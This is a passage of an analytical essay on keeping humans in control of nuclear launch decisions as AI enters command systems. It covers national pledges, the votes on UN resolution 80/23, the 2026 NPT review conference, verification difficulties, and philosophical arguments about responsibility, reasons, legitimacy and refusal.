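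In comments on a UN resolution about military AI adopted in December 2024, Russia and Pakistan both favoured human control but disagreed about the phrase "meaningful human control". Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint and held that the human who decides to use force bears responsibility for it. But it opposed putting several popular phrases, including "meaningful human control", into international agreements because international law does not define them. Pakistan supported "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

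China restated its position in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. The government wanted humans to take ultimate responsibility and "all relevant weapons systems" to remain under human control, a phrase that doesn't single out nuclear weapons. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control".

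Governments made their most recent statements in national reports to the NPT review conference of spring 2026. Russia reported that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. France referred to the 2022 joint paper. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. It dropped the word "critical" from the earlier wording. If deliberate, that change would make the pledge slightly broader.

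Israel and North Korea have made no such pledge. Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise who would launch them. North Korea is more worrying because a law it adopted in 2022 orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its command system. The law doesn't specify whether officers or machines would carry it out.

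Governments seem to have given up little by making the seven pledges, since Lin knows of no serious proposal to let software decide on a launch. All seven are also political statements that a government could withdraw without breaking a treaty. The American pledge has at least survived a change of president, even though the new administration largely reversed its predecessor's AI policies. This suggests that the pledge reflects something more lasting than one president's opinion, perhaps the armed forces' wish to keep control of their weapons.

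### Four wordings and three systems

The Arms Control Association describes the pledges as a "broad but loose consensus". The looseness becomes a problem when someone has to decide whether a particular system is acceptable.

Suppose a government is considering three systems. The first merges satellite and radar data and alerts the president that an attack is under way before any officer has checked its conclusion. The second ranks retaliatory strikes and shows the president the top three. The third is an automatic retaliation system that stays off in peacetime. If the president switches it on during a crisis, it will launch without further orders when its sensors detect nuclear explosions at home and nobody in the leadership responds to its signals.

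The table applies the plainest reading of four official wordings to these systems. A government lawyer could argue with several of the entries.

| What humans must control | AI issues the attack assessment | AI ranks the strike options | Leader switches on automatic retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The decision to use" nuclear weapons (US and China, 2024) | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
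| All actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision (US, UK and France, 2022) | Forbidden unless a person takes part in the assessment | Forbidden without a person's involvement, if ranking counts as critical | Forbidden |
| "Positive human actions" in execution (US law) | Outside the wording | Outside the wording | Forbidden if the weapons launch themselves, unclear if crews obey a machine's order |
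| Command, control and communications as a whole (General Assembly, 2025) | Allowed under human supervision | Allowed under supervision, if the tool belongs to the command system | Forbidden, since nobody may be left to supervise it |

The US-China wording permits both advisory systems, even though together they would determine nearly everything the president knows about the attack and the possible responses. The wording is less clear about automatic retaliation, and two governments could sign it and disagree in good faith about whether it allows such a system. Defenders of automatic retaliation could say that the leader made the decision by ordering retaliation if an attack arrived, and that the machine only checks whether one has. But during a missile warning, a large part of the leader's decision is judging whether the attack is real. The leader's order would also be based on what was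 known when the system was switched on, and the situation may be very different by the time it fires.

The allied wording is the only one of the four that clearly covers the information on which a leader acts. But the government that builds a system also judges which actions are "critical", and it could argue that ranking the options is a mere convenience because the president can still open the full book of plans. The word "involvement" is also easy to satisfy. An officer who has twenty seconds to confirm the software's assessment is involved in it but hardly controls it. The wording also doesn't require that a human make the decision; it assumes that one does and covers only the steps before and after.

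The formula in US law applies only to the last part of the launch chain. It would rule out missiles that fire themselves, but it might not rule out a system, switched on by a president, that automatically sent launch orders to human crews. Each crew would take a positive human action by turning their keys, and from inside a silo or a submarine they could not tell that a machine had sent the order. They would be executing a decision by the president only if a conditional order given in advance counts as one. Congress also worded the principle fairly softly, declaring that AI "should not compromise" it.

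The General Assembly's wording covers the most equipment but requires less of the people who run it. A person who watches a system and can shut it down might satisfy its call for "control and oversight" without ever approving a particular output. The wording also covers only systems that belong to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so it probably would not cover a language model that an analyst runs on an office computer elsewhere in government, even if the model's output reached a nuclear briefing.

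The seven governments therefore clearly agree on quite little. None of them would let a machine start a nuclear war without a human order. A state could keep the promise that Biden and Xi made and still automate most of the work that leads up to the decision.

### Resolution 80/23

Mexico began consultations in July 2025 to turn these separate pledges into a common demand. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists Mexico, Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the draft's main sponsors. All six had joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has accepted.

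The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to explain voluntarily how they carry them out. It also called for common understandings and confidence-building measures in existing disarmament forums, and put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session.

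In the preamble, the sponsors said they feared that AI could distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to decide. They also feared that malfunctions, intruders or false outputs could cause an accidental or unauthorised launch. They took note of the US-China statement and of the British and French pledge, and urged other governments to make similar declarations. The nuclear-armed states then rejected the document, even though it drew on their own statements.

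The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The opponents were six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea) and Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). China, India and Pakistan abstained. Resolutions of this kind are recommendations and are not legally binding.

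### Benefits, scope and definitions

France spoke for itself, Britain and the United States in its *Explanation of vote* (2025). It gave only one reason for their vote: the resolution did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. It then repeated the three allies' pledge on informing and executing nuclear decisions.

This complaint has some merit. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, where the sponsors thought AI might improve verification and transparency. It doesn't mention that machine learning might also help an early-warning crew recognise a faulty sensor or a false track. In the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Japan said it abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland thought the sponsors could have paid more attention to how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also suspected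 them of blaming AI for dangers that affect any digital system, such as intrusion and malfunction.

Switzerland still voted for the resolution. So did Australia, which raised the same point about balance in the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) but saw the text as a useful signal that the world expects human control over nuclear use. A government could evidently accept a resolution without a paragraph about benefits, at least if it had no nuclear command system of its own. The omission explains an abstention better than a vote against.

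India abstained partly for this reason. Its delegate told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI could improve NC3 and governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report that Pakistan, by contrast, considered the text too narrow because it ignored nuclear risks from AI outside NC3. One such risk is that AI in conventional forces could help an enemy find hidden missiles or submarines. Pakistan also complained that the sponsors had overlooked how much nuclear states differ in how they run their command systems and in what they disclose. Mennesson and Harjani report only that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-armed states.

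Mexico had little chance to answer these objections in the committee, because UN rules forbid the sponsors of a draft from explaining their votes on it. The day before the vote, Mexico's delegate argued that the text reflected proposals from many governments, cost nothing and created no new body, and that leaving the subject alone could lead to catastrophe. The sponsors had also made concessions. States would report on their policies only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition and the nuclear powers had still refused to support the text.

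A year later, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto addressed the benefits more directly at a forum in New York, described in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). He accepted that AI might process data faster, identify threats more accurately and give commanders a better picture of events. But he worried that the same speed could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. He also pointed out that governments would have to interpret the behaviour of complicated machines as well as the intentions of other states. He could be right about both the benefits and the risks, since software that detects threats more accurately could still rush the people who use it.

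Some supporters worried that demanding a careful launch procedure might make nuclear weapons seem more acceptable. Zimbabwe said its vote did not give anyone licence to use or threaten to use them, and Iran said that reducing risks was no substitute for disarmament. This worry explains why the sponsors wrote "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" into three of the resolution's four operative paragraphs.

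Russia objected that governments had not agreed on what counts as artificial intelligence or as human control, and that any commitment made without such agreement would be speculative and open to many interpretations. India also wanted more discussion of concepts that states understand differently. Switzerland voted in favour but thought the text failed to address what human control requires for nuclear weapons in particular.

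Russia was right about the vagueness. If officials from different governments tested the three systems above against "human control and oversight", they would almost certainly disagree. But vagueness is a weaker reason for refusing to sign than Russia suggested. Governments often agree on a phrase first and argue about its meaning later, as Sunstein's legislators did with their margin of safety. Russia has used "human control" in an official comment without defining it. It has also opposed phrases that diplomats introduced to make the idea more precise, such as "context-appropriate human control and judgement", arguing that these have no agreed definition either. A government that always required an agreed definition first could never join the talks that might produce one.

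### Where should governments negotiate?

Russia replied that states with nuclear weapons should lead the discussion, because the subject is extremely sensitive and is part of the wider strategic balance between them. It considered the General Assembly's effort premature. The argument has some merit, since these governments know how their command systems work and would have to carry out any agreement. Australia voted yes but made a milder version of the same argument, and encouraged Mexico to keep talking to the nuclear powers. However, all other countries would also suffer if a faulty system started a nuclear war, so they have a fair reason to want a say.

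Another vote on the same day suggests that the forum mattered a good deal. The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Israel and North Korea opposed it too. But Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, although it also planned further UN talks. These five seem willing to let the whole membership discuss military AI, but less willing to let it discuss their nuclear command systems. Mennesson and Harjani think the nuclear-armed states feared that even a non-binding resolution would create expectations about how they should behave. That explanation is an inference from the votes, but it fits them better than the complaint about benefits.

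The United States had a more general objection. It had supported an earlier version of the military AI resolution in 2024, but in 2025, Klare reports, it argued that the text might lead towards a global governance regime with centralised control over a critical technology. It made this argument about the broader resolution, not 80/23, though it would apply to both. Israel explained its votes on several other nuclear texts on 30 October and 3 November without mentioning 80/23.

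All five of the nuclear powers that the NPT recognises attend its conferences, and all five had made pledges by 2026. The first draft of an outcome document for that spring's review conference referred to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, but the reference had been removed by the fourth revision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A passage on reducing the risks of emerging technologies and of interference with command and control had also been removed. The revision gave more space instead to discussing the "risks and benefits" of such technologies, the kind of balance that Britain, France and the United States had found missing from the General Assembly's text.

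It is unclear who removed the sentence on human control. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft, which shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The commitments it describes were to reduce the number and importance of nuclear weapons, so the sentence on human control may have been removed for another reason, such as the conference president's wish for a short text. The omission of a joint statement on human control from the late drafts is strange because the United States, Russia and France had each affirmed the principle in their own reports to the same conference.

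The conference closed on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. This was mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran's nuclear programme. AI was not the cause. The next review conference will take place in 2031, but even a successful one could not cover every arsenal, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

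The states that have renounced nuclear weapons found it much easier to agree. In December 2026 the 75 parties to the prohibition treaty held their first review conference in New York. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it. The parties warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks of nuclear weapons, and they called on every nuclear-armed state to ensure human control (Associated Press, *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

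Resolution 80/23 received 118 votes, far more than the third of all states that Finnemore and Sikkink associate with a norm cascade, but votes alone don't make its call for human control of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) effective. As with landmines, support counts for more when it comes from states that have something to give up, and no nuclear-armed state has yet backed this demand.

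That leaves direct talks between nuclear-armed states, where Russia wanted the subject discussed. The Biden-Xi statement shows that two rivals can agree on at least one sentence in such talks. As of July 2026, however, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to put human control into practice or enforce it, so leaving the subject to direct talks may mean postponing it.

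### Checking a promise about software

Even a precise agreement would be very hard to verify. Under past arms control treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used satellites and on-site inspections to count missiles and bombers. Satellite images can't show whether an officer reviewed a computer's assessment before it reached the president. Command posts that look identical may run different programs, and inspectors couldn't be sure that a program they had approved wasn't changed hours later. If they examined the system thoroughly enough to verify compliance, their government would also learn a lot about how to attack it.

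Governments disagree even on whether to study the easier problem of verifying disarmament. At the same session of the First Committee, Brazil and Norway proposed a group of scientific and technical experts to study it. Russia opposed the proposal, arguing that nobody should design verification methods before there was a specific treaty to verify, and announced that it would boycott the group. The United States voted against the proposal because of the cost. France and India voted in favour, although India had reservations about how the group would work. The proposal didn't concern AI, but the dispute suggests that governments would also struggle to agree on inspecting software, which would be much more intrusive than counting warheads.

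The sponsors of resolution 80/23 seem to have recognised this, since they asked only for published policies and voluntary explanations. That is weak verification, but it has some use. If a government published a list of the steps that a human must perform, other governments could compare it with their own and ask about anything missing. Officers and engineers inside the system could also cite the list when someone proposed automating one of those steps. The list need not help an attacker much, provided it left out how the steps are carried out.

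How much it would reassure a rival depends on trust, and there was very little of that in 2025 and 2026. In the speech explaining the three allies' vote on AI, France accused one unnamed nuclear power of an opaque build-up and another of dangerous nuclear rhetoric in a war of aggression. Three days later the American delegate blamed China and Russia by name for refusing serious arms control. At the NPT conference, Flatoff and Kimball report, a Chinese official accused "one certain country" of exaggerating nuclear threats to justify trillions of dollars of spending, and said China had no interest in the multilateral talks that country proposed. By then New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian commentary from ORF, lists such rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between states with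 and without nuclear weapons among the main limits on what the resolution can achieve.

Mistrust especially weakens a pledge that nobody can check. A Chinese planner who believes that the United States is preparing to disarm China will take little comfort from a promise that an American president would give the launch order personally. An American planner cannot rule out that Russia still keeps a working version of the Soviet Perimeter system. Keeping it would be consistent with Russia's promise that humans play a "decisive role," since Perimeter left the last step to an officer.

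## Why hold that a human must make the decision?

The governments that promise human control of nuclear weapons rarely explain why it matters who decides. Philosophers have offered reasons, mostly in debates about autonomous weapons in conventional war. Some people want a human in control so that someone can be blamed when things go wrong, according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). Others think that only humans can apply the laws of war, because the people who wrote those laws had human soldiers in mind.

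People's reasons for opposing AI control of nuclear launch affect whether they could change their minds. Someone who objects because current software makes too many mistakes opposes delegation for now, and better software could win them over. Others oppose it in principle because they think a machine must never make this decision, however well it performs. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether they would still object if an AI judged nuclear crises better than any human. Such an AI would recognise real attacks more reliably, foresee the consequences of each response more accurately, and more often choose what careful people would endorse afterwards.

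### Who answers for the deaths?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no targeting error. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, but whom should a court try here? Sparrow's argument runs as follows:

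1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, nobody can fairly answer for it.
3. Therefore armies may not use such weapons.

He defends the demand for responsibility mainly as a matter of respect. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds the practical point that war crimes trials would be impossible if courts could not identify a culprit.

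Sparrow considers the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine, and argues that none of them can fairly be held responsible for the bombing. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, they can neither predict nor control what it does, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer would be responsible for an artillery shell that landed off target, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders don't determine its choice, and punishing the officer would be unfair. Punishing the machine makes sense only if it can suffer. If it could suffer in a way that ought to trouble us, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk. The philosopher Andreas Matthias had used the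 term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine does serious harm and no human can fairly be held responsible.

Sparrow compared these weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to be held responsible for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in and around Uganda, and nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. Anyone who gives a task to someone not competent to do it is negligent and therefore responsible for the result. Simpson and Müller conclude that the people who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon, often including senior officers and politicians, are responsible for it too.

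Others have tried to close the responsibility gap in similar ways. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who could have left the weapon switched off keeps enough control to deserve blame. Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes "blank check" responsibility, where a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Sparrow worried about punishing officers unfairly, but a leader who volunteered knowing the risks would have little reason to complain.

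These replies seem right about a government that openly hands the launch decision to a machine. The decision would be very easy to trace to the leader who made it, and that leader would know that a mistake could kill millions. It's less clear what holding the leader responsible would achieve. After a large nuclear war there might be no court to try anyone and few of the victims' relatives alive to ask for an explanation. In that case Sparrow's practical point about trials would no longer apply, though his point about respect still would.

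Simpson and Müller admit a smaller gap, in which someone is responsible for a death but nobody deserves blame. If engineers build a bridge to withstand reasonable conditions and the worst rain in 300 years brings it down, nobody need be at fault. A regulator might approve a malaria drug that makes one patient in a thousand hallucinate. The company is responsible for the hallucinations because it knowingly sells a drug that causes them, but it may have done nothing wrong.

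A government could defend a mistaken nuclear launch in the same way if it had first decided how many mistaken launches were acceptable. But nobody could check the system against that standard the way regulators check a drug, by its record across many patients, because a launch system would face very few real crises and might not survive its first failure. Simpson and Müller think the important moral question is whether a weapon distributes risk fairly. Much of the risk from a launch system would fall on foreigners who had never agreed to it, which is a better objection than the difficulty of finding someone to blame.

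The responsibility gap is more plausible when nobody has openly delegated anything. Sparrow points out that his problem can arise even if a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may see only icons that software has labelled "friend" or "foe", and it's unclear how much the pilot is to blame if a label is wrong. A president who relied on an automated attack assessment would be in a similar position. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI and tactical nuclear weapons, describes a hypothetical system that estimates a 70% chance of a second enemy nuclear strike. If leaders act on that estimate and the strike was never coming, the blame could fall on the operator or the developers. Dozens of officials might each have had a sensible reason to adopt one piece of the software, so there would be no single decision to trace its use back to.

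### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser wanted an objection to killer robots that better engineering could never remove. In *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher examined their paper from the same year.

They first argued that machines can't exercise moral judgement because nobody can reduce it to rules. They relied on John McDowell, who held that any moral code, however subtle, would seem wrong in some cases if applied mechanically. Danaher replied that a programmer need not write such a code, since a machine could learn from many sample cases. His reply looks stronger now than it did in 2015, because large language models discuss hard moral cases even though no programmer wrote a rule for each one. They may still judge badly, but it is hard to maintain that a machine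 needs a complete set of moral rules before it can judge at all.

Their other argument doesn't depend on rules:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war must act for the right reasons.
2. A machine doesn't act for moral reasons, even when it does exactly what a good person would do.
3. Therefore a machine should not decide to kill.

The requirement comes from the just-war tradition, in which a fighter needs a right intention as well as a legitimate target. If a racist joins the army for the chance to kill people he hates, most people think something is wrong with what he does, even if he obeys every rule of war and kills only legitimate targets. They also would not want a government to recruit an army of sociopaths, even law-abiding ones. Purves and his colleagues think a machine resembles a sociopath because moral considerations mean nothing to it.

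But the victims may have no reason to care whether the decision-maker has a conscience. Danaher describes a conscientious soldier who is slow to establish the facts and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no conscience that does so 5% of the time. If the army sends the soldier, fifteen more attacks in every hundred will hit the wrong target, just so that someone with a conscience can make the choice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says this may preserve moral purity while permitting greater harm, and notes that people already delegate life-and-death decisions to automated air defences.

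*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers don't always act for the right reasons either. A machine that can't act for the wrong reasons may be preferable to troops who probably, but not certainly, act well. Political leaders can also act for the wrong reasons. A president might retaliate out of revenge or to avoid looking weak, and no launch procedure checks a president's motives.

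Purves and his colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that the machine's lack of right reasons always counts against using it, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes, for example, can outweigh this. This makes their position easier to defend but less useful for nuclear weapons, where even a slightly lower chance of a mistaken war could save an enormous number of lives. The argument also applies only to decisions to kill, so it is no objection to a machine that could block a launch but never order one.

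### Authority to decide

In most of life, being good at a decision doesn't give anyone the right to make it. A brilliant surgeon still needs the patient's consent, and the wisest person in a country does not become its president by being wise. A nuclear launch could destroy the society in whose name it is ordered, which suggests this argument:

1. Only someone whom a society has authorised, and who answers to it, may make a decision that could end that society.
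2. A machine can't hold that kind of authority or answer for how it uses it.
3. Therefore a machine may not make the launch decision.

*AI In The Line Of Fire* also argues that public institutions in a democracy need to be able to see how a system came to recommend or carry out a nuclear strike. Otherwise civilians can't oversee the system, and people will stop regarding the decision as legitimate.

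One objection is that human leaders hardly meet this standard. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States has promised to keep a human in the loop for the president's decisions. This protects presidential authority from machines but doesn't make the president share it with other people. Voters can remove a president who makes a terrible decision, but only at a later election, which a nuclear war might prevent. Several nuclear-armed states don't have free elections, and the people targeted by the missiles have no vote in the country that launches them.

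Defenders of the argument can reply that some accountability is better than none. Voters choose a president partly for temperament, and journalists and legislators can ask about nuclear policy long before a crisis. A president also has a country and a family to lose. Taken seriously, though, the argument supports involving more people in the decision as well as keeping the machine out, for example by requiring legislators to agree before any first use.

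A society could also choose to authorise a machine. Its legislature could debate the conditions for a launch, publish them and renew them every year. This would involve more public consent than the 1948 National Security Council policy behind the president's sole authority. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh makes a similar case for autonomous weapons in general. He argues that we have to accept people with their biases, but could build unbiased robots to enforce the law, and that using them would perfect the rule of law.

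Legislators can meaningfully consent only to something they understand. They could understand a short rule, such as launching after ten nuclear explosions at home if no leader responds, but a short rule can't allow for circumstances that nobody foresaw. A system that had learned from vast amounts of data might handle those circumstances better, but the legislators would know less about what they had approved. Voters can't fully predict a president either, but they have long experience of how people behave under pressure and no comparable experience of machines.

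### Refusing to launch

A human can also say no. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a missile warning was false and did not report an attack as procedure required. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether a military AI could ever permit that kind of disobedience. The argument is roughly this:

1. Orders, plans and procedures will sometimes call for a launch that would be a disaster.
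2. A person in the chain can refuse to go along, while a machine does what its builders designed it to do.
3. Therefore replacing people with machines removes a safeguard.

It also gives each country a reason to care about its enemy's launch procedures, since an American has at least as much to gain from a Russian officer's hesitation as a Russian does. The same paper suggests that the best arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep humans in control.

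But human feelings don't always lead to peace. The blog Conscious Entities argues that people who praise soldiers for mercy forget that hatred, fear, anger and greed probably caused the war. It suggests that the unemotional Mr Spock from *Star Trek* would be more likely to follow military ethics than a Viking berserker. An angry or frightened leader could start a nuclear war that a machine without such feelings would have avoided.

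The effects of anger and mercy, however, depend on where they occur in the chain of command. An angry officer in the middle can't launch without a valid order, but a doubtful one may be able to delay an order. Suppose five officers must all act before an order takes effect, and each would refuse a mistaken order one time in ten. If they decide independently, the probability that the order gets through is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so someone stops it about 41% of the time. Five identical copies of a program, given the same information, would all obey or all refuse. If the program refused one mistaken order in ten, the five copies would stop only 10% of such orders.

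Real officers are less independent than this, because they share training and often look at the same screens. The safeguard also disappears if the others can still launch when one officer refuses. And people who might refuse a mistaken order might also refuse a genuine one, which is why governments choose and drill launch crews for obedience. Even so, the example suggests that mixed human reactions are useful among the leader's subordinates but dangerous in the leader, because no one above the leader can refuse the order. Requiring a second person's consent would reduce the danger of a leader acting in anger without putting a machine in charge.

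Engineers could also build a machine that could refuse launch orders. If it judged better than any human, it would presumably refuse mistaken orders more often than five ordinary officers would. But whoever controlled the software could remove that ability with an update. A leader who wanted total obedience would find it much harder to change the consciences of hundreds of officers.

### If the machine judged better

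The table compares each argument with the imagined AI to show what the argument's supporters would need to see before they accepted delegation. It includes the ordinary worry about reliability, meaning errors, hacking and behaviour that nobody can explain.

| Argument | If an AI judged better than any human | What would answer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Lapses | Good evidence that the AI makes fewer serious mistakes |
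| Refusal | Mostly lapses | An AI that refuses bad orders and whose owner can't switch that off |
| Right reasons | Survives, but fewer deaths could outweigh it | An AI that really acts for moral reasons |
| Responsibility | Survives, though wrongful deaths would be rarer | A human who fairly takes the blame, or an AI that is itself a moral person |
| Legitimacy | Survives | A society that knowingly authorises the AI and can withdraw its authority |

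Some opponents clearly object in principle, and a lower error rate would not reassure them. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, an essay from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposes building a treaty on the sentence "machines shall not decide to kill". Its author thinks almost everyone who considers the idea of a machine killing people finds it abhorrent, and wants to use that reaction to push for a ban.

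*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* describes the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that human soldiers commit war crimes so often that we should ask only that a machine do better than the average soldier. Machines could meet this standard, and anyone who accepts it can oppose autonomous weapons only until they do. But the standard is difficult to apply to a nuclear launch, because only one leader, Truman, has ever ordered nuclear weapons used in war, so there is no average performance to compare a machine with.

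Many people hold both kinds of objection. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, told a UK Parliament committee that letting AI launch nuclear weapons under pre-delegated authority might strengthen deterrence for a while. He still opposed it, partly because there was "far too much uncertainty" and partly on political, legal and moral grounds. New evidence could reduce the uncertainty without affecting the moral grounds.

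People who oppose letting an AI decide on a nuclear launch "until we have good evidence" may oppose it for a very long time, or forever. Engineers can use many recorded launches to test whether software recognises a missile track, but they have no record of nuclear wars with which to test whether it correctly decides to start or answer one. They could use simulated crises, but the outcomes would depend on the designers' assumptions. The same people could accept an AI that filters out false tracks as soon as next year. They can support the same ban on automated launch today as people who oppose it on principle, while disagreeing with them about much of the software around it.

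Simpson and Müller, who think some autonomous weapons would be permissible, give a reason to settle such questions early. People find it easier to give up an advantage they don't have yet than one they have come to rely on. A government that waited until its deterrent depended on an automated system would find a ban much harder to accept.

### If nobody may launch

Abolitionists, who want to eliminate nuclear weapons, can argue that we shouldn't ask who may decide on a launch, just as we don't ask which official should authorise genocide. If every use of a nuclear weapon is wrong, no one has the right to decide on it, and a rule about who may decide suggests that the right person could do it properly. According to the UN Transcripts, Equatorial Guinea's delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that no nuclear weapons are responsible or acceptable and that a bomb causes devastation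 however it is launched. He was objecting to a text that he thought divided nuclear states into legitimate and illegitimate ones. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, likewise rejected the idea that anyone can manage nuclear arsenals responsibly.

Some of the arguments for a human decision-maker support the abolitionists when applied to nuclear weapons. Sparrow says that weapons of mass destruction are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for which people they kill. This is true even when a president gives the order. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that soldiers' right to kill one another can't pass to machines, which don't understand the value of human life. Most people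 in a bombed city are not soldiers, so humans have no such right to kill them either.

In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than its critics usually admit, but he still thinks such targeting fails to show respect for the enemy. Jenkins and Purves reply, in a 2016 paper of the same title, that autonomous weapons are no different in this regard from weapons people already accept. If they are right, having a human make the launch decision does little for the dignity of the people under attack.

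People can support a rule about an act without accepting the act, though. Someone who opposes the death penalty can still insist that every defendant facing it has a lawyer. Fairer trials do risk making executions more acceptable, but few opponents would withdraw the lawyers for that reason. Nuclear abolitionists have mostly treated human control the same way. In December 2026, the states that joined the prohibition treaty declared that nuclear deterrence is a mistaken concept that threatens everyone's survival, and in the same declaration asked the nuclear powers to keep humans in control, as Jiji Press' *核禁条約、再検討会議が閉幕* reports. The physicians' group IPPNW had campaigned for both the treaty and a permanent barrier between AI and nuclear weapons at a summit at Castel Gandolfo in July. The UN General Assembly tried to address the worry about legitimacy in resolution 80/23 by stating that measures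 to reduce nuclear risk do not replace disarmament.

Abolitionists reject the suggestion that human control makes nuclear weapons safe enough to keep. Parke (2023) wrote that having a human make the final launch decision "would not be enough", partly because people are poor at supervising automated systems. Abolitionists seem to support human control mainly because a human might refuse to launch. They believe that launching is always wrong, so in their view a machine that always refused would be better than any president. They still want a human to decide because the machines that governments are likely to build would sometimes launch.

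Both sides cite the 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, or World Court. The court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996) starts from two rules of war. Armies must never attack civilians or use weapons that can't distinguish them from soldiers, and must not cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. The judges split seven to seven on the finding that using nuclear weapons is generally unlawful, which left open whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, and the president's casting vote carried it. Three of the seven who voted against that finding had also rejected the finding that international law contains no universal ban on nuclear weapons, so they probably thought the split finding too permissive. All the judges agreed that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude those negotiations.

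The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will therefore reads the opinion as ruling that nuclear weapons are generally illegal. Defenders of deterrence can point out that eleven of the fourteen judges found no universal ban, and that the opinion did not declare every use unlawful. The Court also found that no ban had emerged under customary law, partly because a number of states still firmly adhered to deterrence. This may frustrate abolitionists, since it means that nuclear-armed states can prevent such a ban by continuing to rely on their weapons.

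The moral defence of deterrence is that threatening nuclear retaliation prevents wars that would kill far more people than the threat does. A government that disarmed alone might leave its citizens at the mercy of one that had not. A 2023 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that favours abolition concedes that moral arguments won't persuade people who believe nuclear weapons keep them safe until campaigners show that a country could realistically do without them. Japan, the only country attacked with atomic bombs, says it shares the goal of abolition but voted against the General Assembly's text on the prohibition treaty, because it thinks change requires working with the nuclear powers.

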